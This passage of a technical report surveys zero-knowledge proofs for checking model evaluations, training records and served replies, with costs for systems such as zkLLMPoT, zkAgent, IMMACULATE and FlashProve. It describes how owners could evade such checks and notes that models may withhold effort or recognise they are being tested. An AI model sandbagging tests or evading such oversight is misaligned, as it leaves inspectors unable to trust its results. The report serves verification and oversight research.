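- Both sides agree on the inputs, or public randomness selects them after the commitment.
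- The computation has a limit. A circuit has a fixed size, so the parties must cap the length of each reply and the number of steps in each task.
- The scorer is itself a program. If a person decides whether a reply is dangerous, the circuit can check at most that the person signed the verdict.

South and colleagues built their attestations with software that converts a model from a common file format into a circuit. Every proof carries the same hash of the weights, so the owner cannot use one model for some questions and another for the rest. The simplest attestation is a bundle of proofs, one for each answer, from which anyone can calculate the score. The bundle also discloses the answers, so a competitor could train a copy of the model on them, and an auditor could calculate figures the owner never meant to publish, such as error rates for each ethnic group. To hide the answers, the owner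 needs one more circuit, which checks all the proofs and outputs only the score.

In 2024, zero-knowledge proofs were practical only for tiny models. Proving took 0.3 seconds per input for a classifier with 3,600 weights, but 46 minutes per output token for a language model with 250,000 weights, which also needed a 219-gigabyte key. Proof systems have since reached models with billions of weights, and much of the difficulty now comes from the evaluations. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to prove.

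| Evaluation | Inside the circuit | Outside the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | One pass per question, a comparison of the options' scores, a count | Whether the questions and the answer key are any good |
| Perplexity (how well the model predicts a text) | One pass per text, a table of logarithms, a sum | The choice of texts, and abilities that later training adds |
| Refusal rate | Every reply, plus the judge model if the replies are secret | Whether the judge is accurate, and prompts from other sources |
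| Probe on internal values | One pass, plus a weighted sum | Whether the probe detects what its label says |
| Agent transcript | The model's words and the origin of each tool result | Whether the test resembles real use |
| Automated attack search | One reply if the attack works, every attempt if none does | Attacks that the search did not try |
| Test after further training | The retrained model's score, and possibly the training | Other training data and methods |
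| Trial with human participants | The model's replies and the final arithmetic | The participants, their work and its marking |

### Multiple-choice questions

For a multiple-choice question, one pass through the network scores each answer letter. If the scores for A to D are 812, 640, 655 and 790, the owner proves that the model answered A by showing that the gaps of 172, 157 and 22 are all positive. The circuit counts the correct answers and can reveal whether the total passes a threshold without revealing the total itself. For a test of dangerous knowledge, the inspector wants to know that the total is below a threshold. The owner can prove this just as easily by showing, for each question the model got wrong, that another letter scored higher than the correct one.

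Whether the model is fixed before the test questions are known matters more than the cryptography. Luck and colleagues produced a model with a valid proof of over 99 per cent accuracy on a test set known in advance, but it scored under 30 per cent on new questions of the same kind.

### Perplexity and a limit on progress

A language model gives a probability to each token of a text, based on the tokens before it. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and the perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the loss is $(0.693 + 1.386 + 0.693)/3 = 0.924$ and the perplexity is 2.52, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

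This evaluation suits a circuit well because the model doesn't have to generate anything and the scorer needs only a table of logarithms. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for it. The auditor names the measure and the acceptable range, the owner commits to the weights, and the auditor sends the texts only after that. For a text of 512 tokens, the paper reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These totals come from timing each operation separately on synthetic numbers, so a complete proof may take longer.

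Perplexity became a policy question in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based on it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression of text, which is equivalent to better prediction. He wants developers to agree on limits and cross each one only when people can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a stated standard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that about a week later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up.

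Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated to publish its figures because they show competitors where it stands. A zero-knowledge proof would solve this problem with the plan by letting a developer show that a model complies with the limit without revealing the figure.

The parties would first have to agree on units for loss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 130. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.65. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, so the second model would appear to be past that point and the first far from it. Dividing by characters instead of tokens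 would remove the discrepancy, and a circuit can do that easily because the text is public.

A harder problem is that a proof of perplexity is only useful to the extent that perplexity tracks a model's capabilities. Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss (the logarithm of perplexity) an excellent research tool but wrote that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so a model can become more capable without any change in its loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the size of this effect for models with public weights. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on an index of general ability rose about half as fast over time as they did at the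 frontier of models with public weights. Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed of the leading private models, but if it held for them, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

### Refusals

A refusal test sends harmful requests to a model and measures how often it complies. The replies are free text, so a second network, called a judge model, usually labels each one.

Suppose the owner commits to a model, public randomness then selects 1,000 prompts from an agreed collection, and the model refuses them all. A model that complied with 0.3 per cent of the collection would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.3 per cent. The proof guarantees that the 1,000 refusals are genuine, but it does not lower this limit or extend it to prompts from outside the collection, such as an attacker's.

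Even within the collection, the bound applies only to the average across all prompts. If 0.2 per cent of the prompts concern nerve agents and the model complies with every one of them, it still has a 13.5 per cent chance of passing. The inspector can address this by drawing a separate sample from each category, as OATH does for each group of customers.

An inspector who may read the model's replies can run the judge on them, so the owner only has to prove that the model produced them. But a failed refusal may contain usable instructions for a weapon, which the owner should not hand over. The owner then also has to prove the judge's calculation, so the judge has to be in the circuit.

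*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents the kind of proof needed for a refusal test scored by a judge model. It covers reward models, which score replies so that developers can train other models to earn higher scores. For a reward model with 8 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, producing the proof took 206 seconds, three-quarters of which went on showing that the weights matched the commitment. Checking took 2 to 5 seconds across all the models tested. The quantised reward model and the original agreed on which of two replies was better in 93.5 to 99 per cent of comparisons, with lower agreement on longer texts. A refusal test can't tolerate many such errors, because a judge that mislabels 1 per cent of refusals would report about ten failures in 1,000 replies even if the tested model refused every time.

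Liao and colleagues also found that a correct proof of a score can easily be attached to the wrong context. They changed the context of an ordinary proof in six ways, such as swapping the request it answered or the commitment to the model. The proof remained valid each time because its public statement included none of these details. Their own system rejects all six changes, but its proof doesn't cover the step that turns text into the network's first numbers. An owner could therefore feed in the numbers for a harmless reply and attach the score to a harmful one.

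A valid proof of the judge's calculation also does not show that the judge is accurate. If the judge misses one harmful reply in five, the bound in the example rises from 0.30 to 0.37 per cent. This correction assumes that the model's failures are no harder to spot than those used to measure the judge, which may be false if the model's owner had access to the judge during training.

Liang and colleagues suggest a test that needs less computation and no judge. The owner would use the loss calculation to prove how much probability the model gives to a prewritten refusal after each harmful request. This takes one pass per prompt, but a model that refuses in different words gets a poor score, and one that apologises and then answers anyway could get a good one.

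### Probes on internal values

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal values as input. It might multiply the values at one layer by a list of weights, add up the results and raise a flag if the total exceeds a threshold. Developers hope to use probes to detect states such as deception that may not be visible in the output. Since the witness already contains every intermediate value, including a probe in the proof takes very little extra work.

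Choosing the probe is difficult because training one requires access to the model's internal values, which the inspector cannot see. An owner who supplies the probe could choose one that never flags anything. The inspector should therefore require the owner to commit to the probe along with the model, then prove that it works on labelled examples the inspector picks afterwards. For instance, the owner might have to show that the probe flags at least 95 of 100 lies and at most one of 100 honest replies.

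A probe that worked on an earlier version of the model may not work on the current one. If the owner swaps two neurons in a layer along with all their connections, every output stays the same, but the probe now reads the wrong neurons. The lies in the labelled examples are also usually ones the model was told to produce, and the circuit cannot establish whether the probe would recognise lies the model tells unprompted.

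### Agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. If the owner proved only the model's calculation, they could still invent the tool results. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves the tool results as well. It puts the whole transcript, including the tool results, through the model in a single pass, as DeepProve does with a finished reply. The owner then adds a smaller proof for each tool result. For a web page, zkTLS proves that the named site sent that page over its encrypted connection. For a program, a zkVM proves that it ran correctly and produced the stated output.

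On GPT-2 with a transcript of 512 tokens, this took about 0.4 seconds per token, 767 times faster than zkGPT, and the verifier's time fell from 4,361 seconds to 0.42. Wang and colleagues also proved a real run of a coding assistant in 100 seconds. GPT-2 is far too weak to be a useful agent, so its timings are a poor guide to how much computation a serious agent evaluation would need.

For some steps, other designs use evidence that takes less computation to produce. *VET Your Agent* (2025) lets an agent's owner combine cryptographic proofs with trusted hardware and notarised records of web sessions. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) has the agent, or a replay service, run the model again on the recorded input, and then proves that the two outputs match closely enough. Such a proof takes less than a second, but it does not show that the declared model produced the second output, so whoever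 ran the replay has to be trustworthy.

Agent tests also let the owner choose among runs. Tools and random word choices make each run different, so an agent that cheats half the time will soon produce a clean transcript if the owner keeps trying. The inspector has to fix the random numbers and the number of attempts in advance, and count a missing transcript as a failure. If the task is to repair a program, a zkVM can run the tests that check the repair. Detecting cheating usually needs a judge, which has the problems described above.

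### Attack search, further training and human trials

Developers also use programs that search for prompts that break a model's safeguards. Proving that a search succeeded is easy, since the owner needs to prove only one reply, but proving that it failed is much harder because the proof has to cover every attempt. A program that tries 512 variations at each of 500 steps runs the model 256,000 times for a single harmful request. At the 131 seconds per run that Liang and colleagues report for a model with 13 billion weights, the proofs would take more than a year on one graphics processor.

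Spot checks do not help much here because one false record is enough to hide a successful attack. If the owner commits to a log of all 256,000 replies and proves a random 1,000 of them, a single falsified reply would escape detection 99.6 per cent of the time. Spot checks work for OATH because a few false records barely change an approval rate.

Some evaluations train the model further on harmful data before testing it, because a thief with the weights could do the same. Including this training in the circuit makes the proof slow. Liang and colleagues cite 882 seconds to prove one training step on an image network with 10 million weights. The owner could instead leave out the training and prove knowledge of a small change to the committed weights that gives a stated score on a dangerous task. This would show that a thief could make the model dangerous. It could not show that a stolen model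 would stay safe, since a thief might have better data.

Trials with human participants mostly cannot be proved in a circuit. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices simulate the main steps in a biological attack, with and without access to a model, to measure how much the model raises their success rate. The owner can prove that the committed weights produced the replies the novices read, and that the final arithmetic is correct. The inspector still has to trust whoever recruited the participants and marked their work.

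### Secret test questions

Examiners often want to keep their questions secret, both to reuse them and because a question about a weapon can reveal what the examiner knows. But the model's owner needs the questions to run the model for the proof. South and colleagues suggest publishing only a hash of the test set, which hides the questions from the public, though not from the owner, and lets anyone confirm that two models were given the same test.

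The examiner can also publish the hash of the questions before the owner commits to the weights, and reveal the questions to the owner afterwards. The owner then cannot train on the questions, and the examiner cannot be accused of choosing them to embarrass a particular model. As with a commitment to weights, the hash must include a long random number.

Once the owner has seen a question, the examiner cannot safely use it again. To reuse questions, the examiner would need either a joint computation like SecureCROWN, which takes far more computing resources, or protected hardware that both sides trust.

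### Ability and inability

If an owner proves that a hidden model broke into a test computer, this shows that the model is able to do so. In complexity theory terms, the claim that the model has this ability is in NP, and the transcript of the break-in is part of the witness. The owner may even be able to keep the transcript secret, if the scorer is a program that fits in the proof's circuit.

To prove that a model cannot break into a computer, its owner would have to cover every prompt and every set of tools. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens. Robustness verifiers such as CROWN can cover infinitely many inputs, but only within a small region around one input, and only for small networks. Nobody knows a short witness for the claim that a large language model cannot do something.

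An owner can prove only that a model scored low on particular tests, and a low score has several possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, the prompt may have been poor, or the owner may have committed to a weakened model. The model may also have withheld effort, because its training or instructions encouraged this or because it recognised the test. Pachocki expects models to become more aware that they are being tested. The proof's soundness rules out none of these explanations, because the low score is true in every case.

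A developer can prove that a committed model predicts text no better than a cap on perplexity allows. The proof doesn't establish that the developer respects the cap, because the developer could commit to a weaker model and keep a better one that breaks the cap for itself.

An inspector can make such evasion harder. The public statement should include the instructions and tools that the model received, and the inspector should choose some of them. The inspector can also ask for a dangerous-ability score and a general-ability score for the same committed model. An owner who weakened the whole model would have to publish a poor general score. If every reply to customers carried a proof that it came from the committed model, the owner would also have to sell the weakened version. However, the owner could still pass by weakening only the dangerous ability.

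### Proofs from an understanding of the network

One possible way to prove claims about all inputs is to work out how the network functions and base the proof on that. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach on small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list, and proves lower bounds on their accuracy over all possible lists.

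A proof can establish how often a network correctly picks the largest number in a list by running it on every possible list and counting the correct answers. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, this takes about 17 million runs, and each extra number multiplies that by 64. A shorter proof uses the network's mechanism. If the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, the proof only has to bound how much the rest of the network could interfere, and one such bound covers many lists at once. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds.

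An owner could in principle put such a proof in a circuit along with the hidden weights, as with the formal proofs from robustness verifiers. The inspector would then get a guarantee about the whole range of inputs, whereas a random sample gives only a statistical estimate. For a dangerous task, an upper limit on the model's success would provide the missing witness for inability.

The main obstacle is that real networks contain many small irregularities that follow no pattern. Suppose the understood part of a network favours the correct answer by 5 points, and 100 unexplained terms each add or subtract up to 0.1. If their signs are random, they usually add up to about 1, and the answer is still correct. The proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they add up to 10, so it fails even though the network is almost always right. Gross and colleagues found that these errors compound as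 the argument moves through the network, and the networks they studied were tiny compared with the models that governments worry about.

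## Is the model in the proof the model that is trained and used?

An owner with a valid test certificate for the weights behind $c$ can still answer customers with different weights. A proof that a reply was computed with the weights behind $c$ shows that the tested model produced it, but both sides also need rules for what happens when the model changes.

### From the test to the reply

The connection takes four steps.

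1. The owner publishes $c$, and the inspector records it with the date.
2. The inspector chooses the tests, and the owner proves the results for the weights behind $c$.
3. When the owner answers a customer, it proves that the weights behind $c$ produced the reply.
4. When the weights change, the owner publishes a new commitment, and the old results stop counting for the service.

A service's behaviour depends on the model's weights and also on the system prompt (the instructions that the provider places before each request), the rule for choosing words, any filter that blocks harmful replies, and the tools the model can use. A refusal test run with a careful system prompt is weak evidence of how the same model behaves without it. The owner should therefore commit to each of these parts separately and list all the commitments in the public statement of every test proof and reply proof.

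A filter is often a second network. To cover it, the owner has to prove that the model produced the reply and that the filter scored it under the limit. If the reply proofs left out the filter, the owner could switch it off after the test and every later proof would still be valid.

The owner doesn't control the system prompts that business customers write, so the inspector should include hostile prompts in the tests. Some customers also fine-tune the model on their own data. Each fine-tuned version has its own weights, so it needs its own commitment and tests. An owner with 10,000 such versions could hardly run full tests on all of them, so the inspector would have to choose some at random.

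### A lab that changes its model every week

Suppose a lab serves a model with 13 billion weights and changes something every week. An inspector requires a score below an agreed limit on 1,000 questions about weapons, and no harmful answers to 1,000 harmful requests. The weapons test uses the inspector's instructions, and the refusal test uses the service's own system prompt and filter. A result lapses when any part used in that test changes.

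| Week | Change | What the lab keeps | What the lab redoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First release | Nothing | All commitments, both tests |
| 2 | New system prompt | Weight commitment, weapons test | Prompt commitment, refusal test |
| 3 | New adapter | Commitment to the base weights | Adapter commitment, both tests |
| 4 | Further training of all the weights | Prompt and filter commitments | Weight commitment, both tests |
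| 5 | New filter | Weight commitment, weapons test | Filter commitment, refusal test |
| 6 | Return to the complete week 3 service | Everything from week 3 | Nothing |

An adapter, like the one in week 3, is a small addition to the weights. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the lab keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, so that the model uses $W + AB$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, $W$ holds about 16.8 million numbers, and $A$ and $B$ together hold 131,072. Since $(W + AB)x = Wx + A(Bx)$, the lab can reuse the old commitment to $W$ in a proof and add small new commitments to $A$ and $B$.

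Reusing the old commitment saves little time. At the speeds that Liang and colleagues report, committing to 13 billion weights takes about half an hour on one graphics processor, while 1,000 answers at 131 seconds each take 36 hours. The refusal test takes another 36 hours. If the replies are secret, the lab also has to prove the judge model's verdicts, which adds about 57 hours at the 206 seconds per text that the reward-model proofs took. The total is about 130 hours, or most of the week, although the lab can divide the work among many processors. The rules have to state whether a new version may serve customers before its results are in.

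Each new version also needs fresh questions, because the lab has seen the old ones. Two thousand a week comes to more than 100,000 a year, and writing good questions about weapons takes experts. Weekly updates give the lab 52 attempts a year to pass by luck. If an unsafe model has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, it has a 93 per cent chance of passing at least once in the year. The inspector should keep failures on record and demand a larger test after each one.

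Proving that an update is small would not justify skipping the tests, because a limit on the change in the weights does not usefully limit the change in behaviour. The lab could easily prove that no weight has moved by more than 0.001, but an output that adds up a million weighted inputs, each equal to 1, could still move by 1,000.

### Proving the training itself

A proof of training connects the weights committed to in $c$ to the process that produced them. The owner claims to know a data set and starting weights that match published commitments and from which an agreed procedure produces the committed weights.

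Training consists of many small steps. For example, suppose a model with a single weight $w$ predicts $wx$, and its loss is the squared error $(wx - y)^2$. If $w = 2$, $x = 3$ and $y = 5$, the prediction is 6 and the error is 1. The gradient, which measures how fast the loss grows as $w$ grows, is $2 \times 1 \times 3 = 6$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the step changes $w$ to $2 - 0.06 = 1.94$. A circuit can check each of these operations. The commitment to the weights after one step becomes the starting commitment for the next.

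In a deep network, each step runs forward from input to output and then backward, passing the error from the last layer to the first. The backward pass consists mostly of matrix products, which sumcheck can prove. At a ReLU neuron, the error passes through unchanged if the neuron is active and becomes zero if it is not. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, prove both directions together. For each neuron's sum $z$, the owner commits to the absolute value $z'$ and to a bit $s$ that is 1 if the sum is positive. The circuit then checks that

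$$z = (2s-1)\,z', \qquad a = s\,z', \qquad g_z = s\,g_a,$$

where $a$ is the neuron's output, $g_a$ is the error that arrives from the layer above and $g_z$ is the error that the neuron passes down. For a sum of −45, $z' = 45$ and $s = 0$, so the output and the passed-down error are both zero.

Because the owner commits to these values at every layer and step, the proofs don't have to follow the order of training. The owner can stack similar matrix products from many layers and steps and prove them with one sumcheck. On a network with 10 million weights that classifies small photographs, proving one operation at a time took 49 seconds per training step. Stacking within each step cut this to 6.2 seconds, and stacking 16 steps cut it to 0.84. Larger stacks didn't make proving faster, because they exceeded the processor's memory, but they reduced the time for checking, to 0.19 seconds per step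 with 1,024 steps stacked.

In zkDL, the inspector's work still grows with the length of the training. Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) present in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, avoids this with recursion. The proof for each step also shows that the previous proof was valid, so the inspector checks only the latest one. That takes about 0.1 seconds however long the training lasted, and the parties need not fix the number of steps in advance. The first version of Kaizen took 22 minutes per step, and a later version took the 882 seconds mentioned earlier for an image network. Proving 10,000 steps would take the later version about 100 days. It would take zkDL about two and a half hours, but the inspector would need half an hour to check the proof. This comparison is rough because the two systems used different types of network.

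Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, moved from small image networks to language models by proving only the training of an adapter. The proof still covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, but the base weights stay fixed. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, one step on a single training example took 122 to 249 seconds to prove, plus 156 to 554 seconds for commitments. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. For the slowest model in *zkLoRA*, 1,000 fine-tuning steps on single examples take minutes to run and three to nine days to prove, depending on how many commitments the owner can reuse. Xia and colleagues also found that work referring back to the fixed weights took about 12 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion weights, whether the text had 64 tokens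 or 2,048.

Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT, from October 2026, proves only the finished model's loss, as a perplexity limit would require. Despite the phrase "proof of training" in its title, it does not prove any training steps, so proving time does not depend on how many there were. An owner can also commit to the model before and after fine-tuning and prove the improvement. In published experiments that Liang and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on biomedical text lowered the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. A proof of this would show that the model improved on biomedical text, but not what data or how many steps produced the change. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a guarantee of a model's provenance.

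| System | What the owner proves | Model | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (2023) | Every training step | Image network, 10 million weights | 0.86 s per step of 64 examples | 0.19 s per step |
| Kaizen (2024) | Every training step | Image network, 10 million weights | About 15 min per step of 16 examples | About 0.1 s in total |
| zkLoRA (2025) | Every step of adapter training | Language models, 3 to 13 billion weights | 122–249 s per step of one example, plus commitments | 1.9–3.7 s |
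| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Loss of the finished model | Language models, 1.1 to 13 billion weights | 41–131 s once, plus commitments | Under 0.5 s |

### Data, step counts and safety stages

A full proof of training can support claims about a model's history that tests cannot, such as claims about its training data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the owner first commits to the data and the weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the same data and weights. An inspector could ask whether any training text contains a listed gene sequence. The answer is reliable for exact matches, but the check would not detect a text that describes the same sequence in words.

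A claim about the number of training steps could support a limit on computing power, but it is of little use unless the starting weights are also fixed. Otherwise, an owner could train for a million steps in secret, commit to the result and then prove only 1,000 further steps. The inspector can prevent this by requiring that the starting weights be generated from a public random seed. The owner could still train the declared model on data written by a large undeclared model, whose computation no proof would cover.

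An owner could also prove that the model went through safety training, for example 10,000 steps of training on refusals. The agreed procedure has to include the learning rate, because with a learning rate of zero the owner could run and prove all 10,000 steps without changing the model. In zkDL, the two sides agree on the number of steps, the learning rate and the optimisation method beforehand. Even then, the proof shows only that the training took place, so the inspector still needs a refusal test to check whether it worked.

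The owner can also influence the model through the random numbers used in training, for instance to order the data. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) shows that a prover who picks the random seed can bias the model while following the training procedure exactly. For example, an owner could train with a hundred seeds and provide a proof only for the run that suits it. Drawing the seed from public randomness after the owner has committed to the data would prevent this. The paper's method instead proves that the model is close to the mathematically best one, which works only for simpler models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression.

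zkDL, Kaizen and zkLoRA all prove training on a fixed data set. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own practice replies and another program scores them. A proof would have to cover those replies and scores as well.

### Checking a random sample of replies

Proving every reply, as FlashProve is meant to do, would connect the service to $c$ directly. Checking a random sample takes far less computation. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an auditor sends queries that look like any customer's. With each reply, the provider returns a commitment to the scores it used to choose the words. The auditor then reveals who they are, and the provider has to prove how far those scores are from the committed model's.

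The test measures distance because the service runs in floating point, where even an honest provider's scores differ slightly from the exact ones. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. If the service gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the committed model gives both 0.5, the distance is 0.1. For Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, an honest 16-bit service exceeded 0.1 at 0.017 per cent of positions, an 8-bit version at 1.7 per cent, and a substitute with 8 billion weights at 11 per cent. The auditor flags a reply if too many of its positions exceed the limit.

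Suppose the provider cheats on a fraction $\alpha$ of replies and the test flags a fraction $d$ of those. The chance that $N$ audits all miss is $(1 - \alpha d)^N$. To bring this down to a chosen value $\eta$, the auditor needs

$$N = \frac{\log \eta}{\log(1 - \alpha d)}$$

audits. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $d = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.05$, $N$ is about 3,000. Guo and colleagues measured higher values of $d$. The test flagged 1.3 to 10.3 per cent of 8-bit replies and 42 to 99 per cent of replies from a smaller substitute model. At 42 per cent, 70 audits are enough. An exact proof that flags every false reply would need 29.

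As in OATH, the number of audits needed does not depend on how many replies the provider serves, but it grows as cheating becomes rarer. Even with an exact proof, catching a provider who cheats on one reply in a million takes about 3 million audits. Sampling is therefore much better at catching broad cheating, such as selling a cheaper model, than at catching a few dangerous replies.

False alarms have to be rare too. Guo and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 honest replies would be flagged, but they got this figure by fitting a statistical model, because they tested only a few thousand replies and saw no false alarms. They propose 3,000 audits a day and allow up to three flags. By their figures, an honest provider has less than a one in 10 million chance of failing on a given day. A provider who cheats on a tenth of replies has at least a 30 per cent chance of failing each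 day, and less than a one in 40,000 chance of going a month without failing.

The scheme slows the service by less than 1 per cent, so customers would barely notice it. Auditing a reply takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating it, but audits are rare. The prototype ran the check in a protected part of a processor and did not produce a zero-knowledge proof. Other tests judge the model from its replies alone, without the provider's help. *CertClaim* (2026) warns that such tests can mistake an honest change of system prompt for a different model.

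The scheme is designed to catch a provider who wants to save money. Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10 per cent of queries and does not use extra computing power to serve a different model. A state might well use that extra power, for example by running both models and choosing, among the words that are plausible under the declared model, those most likely under the secret one. Guo and colleagues also assume that the provider cannot recognise the auditor. A state intelligence service may be able to, and could reserve the secret model for its own officials, whose queries no auditor can sample.

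### Undeclared models and copies

An inspector can request proofs only about commitments it knows of, and committing to one model does not stop the owner from training others. If a state trains a second model and never publishes a commitment to it, nobody asks for a proof about that model, and every proof about the declared model remains valid.

Copies of a declared model cause the same difficulty. The weights are a file that can run in any data centre with enough chips. A ministry could run a copy without the filter and with an adapter that removes refusals, while the public service passed every audit. The owner cannot prove that it has deleted every copy, because copying leaves no trace in the original. A proof that safety training turned one set of weights into another also shows that the owner once had the version without safety training.

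A valid training record can also be for a model other than the one in use. An owner could train model A with a safety stage and model B without one, then prove A's training and serve B. The inspector can detect this in the public service by requiring the last commitment in the training record to match the commitment in the proofs of replies, but cannot detect it where B runs in private.

The model in the proof can differ from the model in use even if the owner is honest. The training proofs need whole-number arithmetic, and zkDL stores each value as a 32-bit whole number, whereas labs normally train in floating point. If the owner trains in floating point and then repeats the run in whole numbers for the proof, small rounding differences build up over thousands of steps, and the two runs end with different weights. The proof then covers only the repeated run, so it applies to the model in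 use only if the owner serves the weights from that run.

An inspector looking for undeclared models needs evidence about hardware. Suppose a state's known data centres could perform 100 units of computation in a month, and its declared training and services use 70. The other 30 might be idle time, ordinary research or a secret model. Proofs of training could support the figure of 70, but the figure of 100 depends on the inspector knowing about every data centre.

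## What would the proofs cost for a frontier model?

In November 2026, Anthropic and its partners released FlashProve, a prototype that proved outputs of a model with 400 billion weights at about 110 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Two years earlier, South and colleagues had needed 46 minutes per token for a language model with 250,000 weights. An owner can now practically prove single outputs of a very large model if the texts are short. Robustness certificates for such a model are still impractical, mainly because the bounds would be too loose to certify anything.

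### From 13 billion weights to 400 billion

*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved one pass through a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes on a GPU. The following year, Qu and colleagues proved a pass through GPT-2, which is about a hundred times smaller, in under 25 seconds, but that proof covered only one new token. Gailly and colleagues describe DeepProve as the first system to prove a language model's whole computation, from the numbers that represent the input words to the choice of the next word. They have run it on GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2.

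NanoZK's main advantage is that its proofs are quick to check, taking 24 milliseconds per layer. If that time stayed the same in larger models, an inspector could check the proofs for 60 layers in about a second and a half.

Another system, VerInf, was the first to reach 400 billion weights. It took 14.3 hours to prove a 1,000-token pass of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. The proof was 93.6 gigabytes, and checking it took 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores, according to 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese account of FlashProve's technical report.

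In August 2026 the start-up Attestable published speeds of 53 and 77 tokens per second on one H100. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable labels these alpha results and calls two limitations temporary: a window of 16,000 tokens and whole-number matrix multiplications. For comparison, noze cites a 2025 preprint that reported 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on a single processor core.

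| System | Model | Hardware and speed | What the owner proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | One GPU, under 15 min | One pass |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | Under 25 s | One pass, one new token |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 | Time grows more slowly than model size | Every token of a reply |
| NanoZK (2026) | Transformers, layer by layer | 24 ms to check a layer | Each layer, with commitments linking them |
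| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | One DGX Spark, 14.3 h | One pass over 1,000 tokens |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Language models, up to 16,000 tokens of text | One H100, 53 and 77 tokens/s | Inference with whole-number matrix products |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | One H100, 110 tokens/s | One pass over up to 1,024 tokens |

The speeds in the table are hard to compare because they were measured on different hardware. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) reports that FlashProve is 5,500 times faster than earlier methods, which is about the ratio between its speed and VerInf's. But VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine much weaker than an H100, so part of the gain comes from the hardware.

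### How FlashProve works

In the first of FlashProve's two phases, the provider encodes the weights and computes a commitment to them, which takes about 39 minutes on one H100. At Liang and colleagues' speeds, this would take about half an hour for a model with 13 billion weights, roughly a thirtieth of the size. Each preparation covers about 16 million requests, and each client downloads about 6.5 megabytes once.

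In the second phase, after the customer has received a reply, the provider runs the model again on the finished text, records the trace and proves it against the commitment. According to 杨, each proof involves about 2,000 sumchecks, and its security depends on a hash function.

Three design choices account for most of the speed. The first takes advantage of Maverick's mixture-of-experts structure, in which many of the layers contain a set of alternative sub-networks, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router picks one of 128 experts, and the token also passes through one expert that all tokens share. Only about 17 billion of the 400 billion weights are therefore active for any one token. FlashProve records only the experts that ran, which cuts the work by about 96 per cent. The proof also has to show that the router's choice was correct, since a provider could otherwise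 send every token through whichever expert it preferred. The inspector learns the model's architecture but not which expert ran.

The second choice is to keep the weights in the computer's main memory. They take up 232 gigabytes and an H100 has 80, so the provider loads them onto the GPU a segment at a time. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a machine with one such GPU and about 290 gigabytes of main memory is enough.

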